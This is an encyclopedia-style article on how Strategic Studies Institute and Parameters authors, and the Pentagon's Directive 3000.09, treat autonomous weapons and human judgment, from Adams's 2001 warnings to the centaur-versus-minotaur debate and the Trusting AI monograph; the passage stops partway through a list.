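# The US Army War College Strategic Studies Institute on autonomous weapons and human control

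## The Institute, the Pentagon's directive and the terms of the debate

The Strategic Studies Institute (SSI) is the research institute of the US Army War College, the school in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where the Army prepares officers for senior command. The college's press publishes the Institute's monographs and *Parameters*, a quarterly journal that first appeared in 1971. Contributors to both include the Institute's civilian researchers, serving and retired officers, teachers at the college and academics from outside the Army. Since 2001, some of these contributors have written about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. They all ask which decisions a human must still make when a weapon can do this.

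The Institute's authors give their own views, and the War College grants them full academic freedom provided that they do not disclose classified information, endanger operations or misrepresent official policy. Their monographs are therefore good evidence of what people in and around the Army argue about, but not of what the Army intends. Official policy comes from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which two of the Institute's authors have criticised, Jeffrey Caton in 2015 and Brennan Deveraux a decade later.

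### Three classes of weapon

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions sort weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Writers on the subject often sort them similarly, by the human's place in a decision "loop," a word the directive does not use.

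| Class | Who selects the target | Usual loop term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks individual targets or a "specific target group" | Human in the loop | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop | A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode |
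| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon, with no human part after activation | Human out of the loop | A drone that hunts for any artillery in an area, with no radio link |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as a person still decides which targets to engage.

Under the directive, the same munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. Suppose that scouts report an enemy artillery battery in a wood, and an operator sends a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on, to search the wood and destroy that battery. This use is semi-autonomous because a person chose the battery, even though the munition has to find it. A battery is a discrete group of the kind the directive allows; the directive's own examples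 include a particular formation of tanks. Now suppose that the operator sends the same munition up a long valley to attack any artillery it meets. Nobody has chosen a specific target group, because the directive does not count a general class of targets as one, or even a specific type, such as one model of tank. In this use the munition is an autonomous weapon, and senior officials must approve it before the Pentagon develops or fields it for that purpose.

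The hardware is the same in both cases. The difference is what the operator knew and intended, which is hard to police. Munitions that lock on to a target after launch count as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will meet only the selected targets. The directive gives no figure for that probability and sets no limit on the age of the scouts' report. If the battery they reported left the wood at noon and another took its place, the munition will attack guns that nobody selected. Two rules narrow this gap. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior approval, and commanders in the field may not use a weapon that lacks this approval in autonomous ways that require it.

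### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central standard for all these weapons is that their design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Officials and commentators often take this to mean that a human must be in the loop. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, calls this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text, and he says the drafters left it out on purpose. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

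Horowitz uses cases to explain human judgment. Since 1980 the Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Nobody then approves each shot, but there is still human judgment at two levels, because a commander has authorised the gun's use and an operator has chosen the mode. In his next case, a pilot fires a future missile that looks for its target with image-recognition software. Jamming has cut communications, so nobody can call the missile back. The human judgment is in the commander's authorisation and the pilot's decision to launch. Horowitz then imagines uncrewed aircraft authorised to find and shoot down enemy bombers. In that case, the commander who approved the mission exercises the judgment.

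With each successive case, the last human decision comes earlier before the moment of firing. Horowitz accepts this because someone accountable has authorised the force in every case. He would drop the language of loops altogether, because it implies continuous supervision that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on their use.

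Others interpret the standard as requiring more. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, takes it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. Parts of the text support this. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But the definition of an autonomous weapon is not limited to operator-supervised weapons, so the drafters foresaw some that no one could override after launch. Horowitz's reading fits the text better on this point, but it leaves the word "appropriate" with little fixed meaning. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reviewed the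 revised directive in 2023 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and objected that neither version explains what an appropriate level is or who determines it.

### Testing and senior review

The directive's more concrete demands concern testing. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic trials against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. After software changes, the weapon must be tested again to check that critical safety features still work.

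The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Its standard is an "acceptable" level consistent with carrying out the mission. This expressly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a commander could reach only by never firing.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. In the first review, the officials check the design, the plans for testing, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they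 require trials under realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not restrict research, experiments and prototypes, since these come before the first review.

Several kinds of weapon escape senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
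- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets falls into none of these categories. The directive requires senior approval for such a weapon but does not forbid it.

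The directive entirely excludes some systems, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

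The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch regards this as a serious loophole, but the waiver is narrower than that suggests, because other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review. A stronger complaint concerns secrecy. In 2019, six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, its most demanding procedure. In January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since, so outsiders have had little basis for judging how strictly officials apply it.

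### What the 2023 revision changed

The amended text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) shows that the Pentagon made only administrative corrections to the directive in 2017. By 2023 the Pentagon's own rules required it to renew, revise or cancel the document. Horowitz adds that people had misread the original, with many inside the Pentagon thinking that it banned autonomous weapons and campaigners outside suspecting a hidden stockpile of them.

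The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). The revision kept the definition of an autonomous weapon, the judgment standard and the double review. Its additions include the ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to advise the reviewers. Designers must now limit an engagement by geographic area as well as by time. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. But the revision also widened the exemption for defensive weapons, which in 2012 covered only the protection of crewed platforms and installations and now also covers the protection of uncrewed vehicles.

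Human Rights Watch found some of the rewording troubling. It noted that tests once had to "ensure" that weapons were robust and now need only provide "sufficient confidence". This does soften the policy section, although the section on testing still uses "ensure". Human Rights Watch also worried that the new definition of unintended engagement leaves out unintended harm other than attacks on the wrong target. But the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers much of the concern.

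The removal of the word "control" is more revealing. The 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text describes the same risk as interference by unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official told campaigners that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that dropping it was cleaner. American diplomats had been objecting to the word in international talks.

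### The order for a new version

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. It is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Unless a newer version comes to light, the 2023 text is the version to rely on.

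The memorandum gives few hints about content and does not mention appropriate levels of human judgment. It does require military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, so the idea that the drafters removed in 2023 could return in another form. Congress may also settle part of the matter. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would write the judgment standard into law.

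Outside experts disagree about how much the definitions need to change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone or missile carries out the attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update.

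### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Article 36, a small British organisation that works on the humanitarian effects of weapons, proposed the rival standard in 2013. It called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase spread quickly among campaigners and governments. It started from the view that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, or for a person who doesn't understand the situation to press a button whenever a computer prompts them. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second case.

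Many people take "meaningful human control" to mean that a person must control the weapon until impact. According to Horowitz, the American objection is that the phrase implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. The phrase's originators meant something broader. In a 2016 paper for diplomats, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 described control as a set of processes and rules that begins long before an attack. They wanted predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and where it would be used, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and a system that holds people accountable afterwards. Much of that list has a counterpart in Directive 3000.09's rules on testing, training, interfaces and limits of time and area.

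The two standards are thus closer in practice than the dispute over wording suggests. Britain's defence ministry combines them, speaking of meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The sharper disagreement is about what should happen when a weapon falls short. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans no category of autonomous weapon and has officials judge each weapon separately.

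States have argued over these positions since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus because limits on a weapon achieve little if the states that build it do not join, but this rule also lets any one of those states block an agreement.

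## From warnings about machine speed to a survey of autonomous weapons, 2001 to 2015

*Parameters* published warnings about the loss of human control a decade before the Pentagon had a directive on autonomous weapons. In the journal's last issue of 2001, Thomas K. Adams, a retired Army special operations officer, predicted in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. The journal reprinted the article in 2011. In 2015, SSI published Jeffrey Caton's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a survey of the technology, law and ethics. Caton had spent 28 years in the Air Force and five on the War College faculty, and wrote the paper as an outside researcher funded by the college.

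### War beyond human senses

Adams took the term "human space" from Robert J. Bunker, who used it for the battlefield that people can perceive with their senses. For most of history, Adams wrote, war meant people running, dodging and throwing things at each other, and gunpowder only improved the throwing. Radar began to change this by letting crews fire at green marks on a screen and pilots destroy aircraft they never saw. Cruise missiles then took over missions that had once needed a crew, and the Phalanx gun could find, track and engage a target by itself. Horowitz's later account of the gun is consistent with this, because it places human judgment in the decision to switch modes rather than in each shot.

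Adams thought the main cause of the change was the automation of information. Paul Mann, who summarised the article in *Aviation Week and Space Technology* (2001), reported that Adams expected weapons to become "intelligence agents" that would search for and analyse targets, help decide whether to attack, choose and release munitions, and report the results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that technology could only equip the warrior, not replace him. Adams answered that computers were still far from their theoretical limits, and that the difference between a machine that assists with an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming".

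That may be technically right, but it does not settle who will decide. If only software separates the two machines, an army can choose not to write it, or to allow its use only under set conditions, which is roughly what the Pentagon did in 2012. A person too slow to approve each shot can still decide where and when to send the weapon, and against what targets.

All of these claims are predictions, as is a line Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted from the article, which says future generations "may come to regard tactical warfare as properly the business of machines". Adams was describing how attitudes might change, not advising the Army to hand over tactical decisions. Caton made detailed proposals for Pentagon policy 14 years later.

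Some of the plans that Adams cited as signs of the trend came to little. In mid-2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to its draft defence bill to speed up work on unmanned combat systems. It wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within 15. The Army was planning a force that would include a robotic gun vehicle, and it pursued the idea through the Future Combat System, a $200 billion programme in which 10 of 18 systems were to be unmanned. The Army cancelled the programme in 2009 and, according to Caton, salvaged little of it.

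The Army went from 162 ground robots in 2004 to about 7,000 by 2012, but it bought them for jobs such as bomb disposal and clearing routes. In 2012 the Army Research Laboratory's robotics programme admitted that a soldier could not usefully tell a robot to block the back door of a building. The robots' limited ability to interpret their surroundings, rather than human slowness, was the obstacle to autonomy on the ground in those years. But Caton shared Adams's expectation about speed. He thought swarms of weapons would probably communicate and react faster than people could follow, and that the Army needed doctrine for this.

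### Distance from killing

Other contributors worried about how distance affects the people who use force. As Caton recounts, D. Keith Shurtleff wrote in *Parameters* in 2002 about a video that General Norman Schwarzkopf showed to the press during the 1991 Gulf War. In it, a truck crosses a bridge just before a precision bomb destroys the bridge, and Schwarzkopf joked that the driver was the luckiest man in Iraq. Shurtleff used the episode to show how video can disengage people from the violence they watch. He wanted the Army to keep technology that makes war safer for its own side, but to find ways to counter the detachment it brings, which can make war more acceptable and perhaps more common.

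Caton gives the counterexample of soldiers who named a bomb-disposal robot Scooby-Doo and grew so fond of it that they wanted it repaired after an explosion wrecked it. This is weak evidence against Shurtleff, because affection for a machine that protects one's friends has little bearing on feelings towards the people a bomb hits.

Alan Dowd made the political version of the argument in *Parameters* in 2013. He warned leaders against a "Jupiter Complex", a term from the Second World War for the Allies' image of themselves as righteous gods hurling thunderbolts at the wicked. He argued that armed drones take this idea to its limit because the side that uses them risks no lives of its own. Caton cites a 2014 RAND Corporation report, which concluded that less fear of casualties may lower the threshold for intervention, and that other countries may respond to armed drones in the same way. He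 also cites a count of at least 475 decisions under President Obama to use lethal force in countries where the United States had no troops fighting on the ground. The count is consistent with the theory, but does not show how many of those decisions a president would have made without drones.

Dowd's article was one of several on drones in *Parameters* that year. All of them concerned remotely piloted aircraft, in which a distant crew controls the weapon. Greg Kennedy argued that drone strikes could increase attacks on the governments Washington was trying to support, because local people direct their anger at the nearest authority. W. Andrew Terrill found that Yemenis resented the strikes largely as a violation of their sovereignty. Jacqueline Hazelton wanted leaders to consider whether the United States was at war in a country and had permission to strike there. These objections would apply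 equally to autonomous weapons. Dowd's complaint that unmanned aircraft remove deliberation, doubt and gut instinct from the battlefield applies better to autonomous weapons than to drones, since a remote crew can still hesitate.

### Autonomy that changes during a mission

Caton mainly argues that autonomy is a relationship between a system and its operator, not a fixed property of the system. The relationship can change several times in one mission, and different parts of a system can be in different modes at once. For example, an operator may be steering a drone's camera by hand while the autopilot flies the aircraft. Caton considers this aircraft autonomous because it is flying itself, and objects to a Pentagon planning document that treated remote control and autonomy as mutually exclusive.

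He would have planners ask when a system can act autonomously, when the mission plan calls for it to do so, and when it might do so by accident. Planners cannot answer the last question from a label such as "semi-autonomous", because a weapon that is supposed to wait for an operator's approval may behave differently if its radio link fails or an enemy interferes with it.

The autopilot example also shows a weakness in this approach. Flying and choosing targets are both functions a machine can perform alone, but only choosing targets takes a decision about killing away from a person, which is why Directive 3000.09 draws its line there. Caton also uses "autonomous weapon system" for everything in the directive's categories, including semi-autonomous weapons, and warns that he uses "drone" and "robot" somewhat interchangeably with it. Much of his evidence, especially on law and public opinion,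 therefore concerns weapons that people aim and fire.

### The first UN expert meetings

States took up the subject quickly after campaigners raised it. A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and a month later the UN's expert on extrajudicial killing, Christof Heyns, proposed that countries suspend work on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), the 117 states in the CCW agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts.

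Delegates from 87 countries attended the meeting in May 2014. They did not agree on any significant issue, but Caton picks out some themes. Some thought that meaningful human control could be a useful way to approach autonomy, and others pointed to the part people play in designing, testing and reviewing a weapon as well as in using it. They disagreed about whether such weapons could comply with the law of war and whether existing law was adequate. They also discussed a possible "accountability gap" and whether closing it would mean examining the responsibility of designers and manufacturers. Many doubted that a robot could ever acquire moral reasoning.

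Before the second meeting, in April 2015, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sent delegates a primer with a working definition of meaningful human control. Caton reproduces its three parts:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
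3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

The definition does not expressly require anyone to watch the weapon after launch or be able to recall it. The pilot in Horowitz's missile example could satisfy it with enough knowledge of what was in the area. The definition is therefore much easier to reconcile with Directive 3000.09 than a demand for control until impact. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Horowitz was also writing on autonomy for CNAS that year.

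More than 90 countries sent delegates to the 2015 meeting, which also ended without consensus. They could not agree on what counted as a lethal autonomous weapon, or whether armed drones did. Some feared that a ban would restrict useful civilian technology. Britain said that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, was the right framework for the discussion. The American delegation wanted to discuss only future weapons, which excluded drones, and said that the Pentagon's directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" their development. Human Rights Watch had told CCW delegates in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* that the directive generally prohibited the use of these weapons for five to ten years, with loopholes. The American description is more accurate, because the directive let senior officials approve such weapons from the start.

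Paul Scharre of CNAS told the 2015 meeting that a consensus seemed to be emerging on the need for human control and judgment. Experts and officials from 21 countries had told the International Committee of the Red Cross much the same in March 2014, a year before the CNAS primer that, Caton notes, might be credited with the consensus. They too were less clear about what meaningful control would involve. After a third informal meeting in 2016, CCW members moved the talks to a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

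### Human Rights Watch's case for a ban

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic built their case in three reports. They published the first, *Losing Humanity*, in November 2012, two days before Carter signed the directive. *Losing Humanity* said that fully autonomous weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years. Its definition included some weapons with a human on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. This is sensible, since an operator with two seconds to stop an attack can barely supervise it.

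The first argument, made by Human Rights Watch (2012), is that these weapons would inherently lack the human qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians. The law requires soldiers to tell civilians from combatants, which often depends on working out what a person intends. Compassion is a non-legal check because it may lead a soldier to refuse to fire even when the law would permit it.

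The 2014 report, *Shaking the Foundations*, added an argument from dignity. It argued that letting a machine decide to take a human life is wrong in itself, because a machine cannot understand what that life is worth. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who spoke at the Red Cross meeting, similarly asked whether handing such decisions to technology diminishes the value of life. Better sensors would not answer this argument, because the objection is to a machine making the decision, however accurate it becomes. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) has since extended the human rights case, stressing that police as well as armies may use autonomous weapons.

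The third report, *Mind the Gap*, was published just before the 2015 CCW meeting and dealt with accountability. Someone should answer for an unlawful killing by a robot, but the report argued that the legal immunity of military operators and contractors would often prevent this. Human Rights Watch had warned in 2012 that without accountability the law would lose some of its power to deter violations. The argument about accountability is strongest when the weapon does something that nobody intended or could have foreseen. It is weaker when a commander sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians, because the commander is then clearly to blame.

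### Replies to the case for a ban

Caton reports that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, challenged the claim that human feelings protect civilians. Arkin told the Red Cross meeting that many war crimes have human causes, such as revenge, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing. Robots have none of these, he argued, so civilians might be safer if armies used robots carefully in the situations where soldiers are most likely to break the law. He admitted that robots might also damage a squad's cohesion and its relations with local people.

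Arkin's point is a fair answer to any argument that relies on compassion alone, because soldiers bring cruelty to war as well as mercy. But it assumes that a robot can recognise a civilian, and Caton thought it would be very hard to build software that could discriminate between targets. It also does not answer the argument from dignity. Caton cites a narrower defence of automation from a British doctrine paper. British doctrine writers argued that in Afghanistan, leaving an automatic gun against rockets and mortars switched off would have done more harm than any collateral damage from using it. That is persuasive for a weapon that shoots at incoming shells, but it has little bearing on weapons that hunt people.

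Caton also warns that adversaries may not follow limits that Western states accept, and quotes a 2014 Australian Army report to the same effect. The European Parliament had by then asked EU members to consider a ban. Caton's warning is a better argument against giving up the weapons unilaterally than against a treaty, which would at least try to bind everyone. It also sits in tension with Caton's view that American conduct sets precedents for other countries, because if they do copy the United States, its restraint has some value even without a treaty.

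Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar at Yale, preferred flexible codes of conduct because nobody yet understood the weapons' benefits and risks well enough to write a treaty. Caton agreed that such codes were worth developing. Human Rights Watch agreed in part, and in its 2012 report it asked roboticists to adopt a professional code. The disagreement is over whether a code is enough. States can revise a code as they learn more, but breaking it need not carry a legal penalty, so it would do little about the accountability gap. If states delay a treaty, they may also be less willing to give up weapons they have already bought.

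### What Caton recommended

Caton thought Pentagon policy already dealt with the big issues being raised internationally, but he wanted the next version of the directive to cover unarmed, unmanned platforms that could hurt people or damage property if they malfunctioned or lost their control link. His example is a driverless supply truck that runs out of control and does as much harm as a stray weapon. The 2023 directive still excludes unarmed platforms.

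He also urged the Pentagon to replace its fixed categories with a framework that would record which functions are autonomous at each stage of a mission and separate planned autonomy from autonomy caused by a fault or an attack. The 2023 directive kept the categories. Keeping them has a practical advantage, because officials need a clear rule for which weapons require senior review, and a description that changes during a mission does not easily provide one. The categories are less useful to a commander who needs to know what a weapon will do when its link fails.

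Caton thought commanders should plan for the level of human control to vary during a mission, and should consider the strategic consequences of any stage in which a weapon acts entirely on its own. He also wanted engineers to build in fail-safe modes for every stage, including stages where nobody expects the weapon to act autonomously. The 2023 directive adopted only part of this advice, in its rule on breaking off an attack, and has no stage-by-stage scheme for human control.

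Caton left autonomous software in cyberspace for later study. He doubted that any authoritative rules would keep pace with the technology. For the near future, he expected that the people who build and use these systems would have to consider the wider consequences themselves.

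## Trust in machines and the question of who commands, 2016 to 2024

Adams expected speed to push people out of tactical decisions, and Caton wanted commanders to plan for periods when weapons acted alone. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, proposed a way to keep people in charge. In a 2016 law journal article, he argued that teams of people and machines would usually outperform either fighting alone. He called this "centaur warfighting", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature.

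Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, philosophers in Australia and the Netherlands, thought AI was more likely to direct teams of people than to take direction from them. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke 2023), published in *Parameters*, compared such a team to a minotaur, with the AI as the bull's head and the people as the man's body.

### The centaur and the counter-rocket gun

Scharre based his case on the different strengths of humans and machines. Machines combine large amounts of data, react quickly and strike precisely, but they struggle with complex, unexpected situations and with moral judgment. His example was the American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM), a radar-directed Gatling gun. It can find and destroy targets by itself, but under Army doctrine an operator authorises each engagement to reduce the risk of firing on friendly forces.

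Scharre wanted militaries to copy this arrangement wherever they could. He also accepted that operators of similar systems might only supervise, with the option to intervene, and that faster combat could make this looser control necessary.

### Why machines may give the orders

Sparrow and Henschke begin by noting that seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder for AI than chess and mathematics. Early researchers had expected the opposite, because people find chess and mathematics hard. In a podcast about the article, Sparrow and Henschke pointed out that no robot could yet walk into an office and find a coffee cup, although software already scheduled which offices to clean.

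Civilian employers have therefore often automated the planning and left the physical work to people. In Amazon's warehouses, software directs workers through handheld devices to the items they need to fetch. It also chooses where goods are stored to reduce collection time, so workers could not find them without it. In long-haul trucking, algorithms assign loads and routes while sensors monitor each driver's speed and performance, and some systems penalise drivers automatically.

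Sparrow and Henschke think military planners missed this pattern because the robots that had succeeded were drones, which meet few obstacles in the air. Robots still fail in mud, snow, forests and towns. People have to haul and load guns, build defences and clear buildings, and on ships they load weapons and service engines. But software can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify targets in near real time. Scharre doubted that machines could judge which targets were lawful. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes this easy, since every enemy tank or submarine in an area may be a legitimate target and existing AI can tell them from civilian objects.

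In Sparrow and Henschke's plainest example, a crew tows, places and loads an artillery gun, while a computer allocates the target or even aims and fires. Ukraine's army had reportedly taken significant steps in this direction by 2022. The US Army was also developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and wanted to add software to detect targets and help plan missions. Officially, this software would only advise. But a soldier who overrules a system with a much wider view may endanger the whole squad, and people tend to defer to machines that have usually been right. Sparrow and Henschke therefore expect soldiers to come to treat its advice as orders. They add Adams's point about speed, which gives armies a reason to allow this.

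The argument seems weakest where it moves from advice to orders. Amazon's workers follow the handheld device because managers installed it and can discipline those who ignore it. Software in a headset has no such authority until officers give it some. Sparrow and Henschke partly concede this, saying that a team can look like a minotaur or a centaur depending on where one draws its boundary, and they hope that human officers would command any AI squad leader.

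Their argument is a stronger objection to the idea that an operator's presence proves human control. If operators almost never overrule the machine, requiring their approval changes little. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this is already true of the Phalanx and of C-RAM, which Scharre uses as his model, though they give no figures on how often crews refuse a shot. "Meaningful human control" still works as a standard, since it already rules out mere button-pressing. But to show that it complies, a government would need evidence that operators have the time and information to disagree with the machine, and sometimes do.

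The argument also exposes a limit in Directive 3000.09. If software recommends a target and a soldier approves it and fires, the weapon is arguably semi-autonomous and so needs no senior review, even though the machine may have made the decision that mattered.

### The ethics of taking orders from a machine

Commanders may have good moral reasons to let machines direct their troops. They have a duty to prevent friendly fire and to spare soldiers needless risk, and a machine that picks out threats faster may help with both. A country fighting for a just cause also has strong reasons to field the force most likely to win.

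Sparrow and Henschke also take objections to AI command seriously. One is that an AI general might use soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more valuable robot. A good record in battle could answer the worry that machines would waste lives, but not the objection that machines should never decide to risk human lives. Kant held that we must treat people as ends and never solely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show that respect. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being subject to arbitrary power, supports a similar objection, because machines cannot take part in the exchange of reasons that keeps power from being arbitrary. Sparrow said in the podcast that machines can produce text that looks like a reason, but they don't stand behind their words as a person does.

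The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke themselves point out that human officers also send soldiers to their deaths, often without justifying it to them, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They conclude that command by machines is not so different from command in general, but they still feel that something is wrong with letting machines command. One difference is that a dead soldier's parents can demand an explanation from a human officer, and a court can punish that officer. They expect the law to deal with this by assigning responsibility to a human further up the chain of command.

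They also argue that if it is wrong for a machine to command people, it is hard to see how a machine could be permitted to kill them. This is a difficulty for anyone who accepts autonomous weapons but objects to AI officers. The comparison probably understates the problem with the weapons, because a soldier agreed to serve and can refuse an order, though with consequences, while the person a weapon selects as a target can neither consent nor refuse.

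Sparrow and Henschke nevertheless say it is "far from clear" that those responsible for winning wars should resist minotaurs. For societies that do want to resist, they suggest building better robots to take over the physical work, but warn that the necessary software might also make machines better at command.

### Scharre's answer

Scharre and Sparrow discussed the two models in a June 2023 War College podcast, *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*. Scharre conceded most of the technical argument and added evidence against his own metaphor. The term "centaur" comes from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of people and computers, and for a time these teams were the best players in the world. Scharre said the human now "just gets in the way". Kasparov has since proposed the model of a shepherd, who chooses the right program for a job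 and leaves it to work.

Scharre's main reply was that people still choose how to use the technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. Scharre wanted militaries to ask which tasks only people should do, even where machines could do them. He described decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. He also doubted that change would come quickly. A former defense secretary had called AI his top priority, but Scharre put its share of the Pentagon's budget at about 1%.

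Sparrow was less sure that armies would be free to choose, because moral objections will be hard to sustain if an enemy hands command to machines and starts winning. Yet one of his own stories supports Scharre. When he asked enthusiasts for autonomy whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said they would. Sparrow's one firm limit was that no country should start a war because a machine chose the moment.

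Scharre's factual disagreement with Sparrow and Henschke is mainly about how fast armies will hand over decisions and whether competition will force them to. Scharre's evidence is about peacetime budgets, while Sparrow's worry is about what happens once a war is going badly, so they may both be right. Their values are close, since both sides want people to make the gravest decisions about force, but neither says how much military advantage a country should give up to ensure this. Much of the remaining dispute comes from using the two images for different purposes. Scharre treats the centaur as a goal, while Sparrow and Henschke offer the minotaur as a forecast, which could come true even if the centaur is a good goal.

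The chess example is a bigger problem for Scharre than the conversation suggested. He originally argued that human-machine teams perform better than machines alone. Wherever that stops being true, the moral reasons for keeping a person in charge remain, but following them may mean losing battles. Others have kept the centaur model of human-machine teams anyway. *Neocentaur*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that robots lag behind software and extends the model to the mental work of headquarters.

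### When a commander can trust a targeting system

SSI had approached the same problem from the commander's point of view two months before the minotaur podcast. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) drew on two years of observing exercises by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which was testing commercially available AI. The software searched images for objects such as tanks, and people decided what to strike. During an early exercise the corps commander, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?"

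Pfaff and colleagues call the choice between speed and meaningful human control a "false dilemma", because AI gives better results when people keep working with it. They compare it with detecting financial fraud, where analysts must constantly update the software as criminals adapt. The comparison doesn't quite work, because fraud analysts improve the software for future cases, whereas an officer who checks a target delays the strike at hand. Elsewhere in the monograph, they accept that human intervention can cause time-consuming bottlenecks. There is still a trade-off, and they more usefully propose a way to manage it.

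Commanders would use a dial to set how much risk they would tolerate. A controller would combine that setting with the software's confidence in each identification. With three levels for each input, there are nine combinations, and each has its own level of human involvement:

- If both risk tolerance and confidence are low, people lead every step and verify whatever the AI contributes.
- If both are high, the AI does everything up to the last step, where a leader reviews the target and gives the order to fire.
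- At the moderate setting, the AI proceeds in much the same way, but a person must inspect its output whenever the confidence score or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold.

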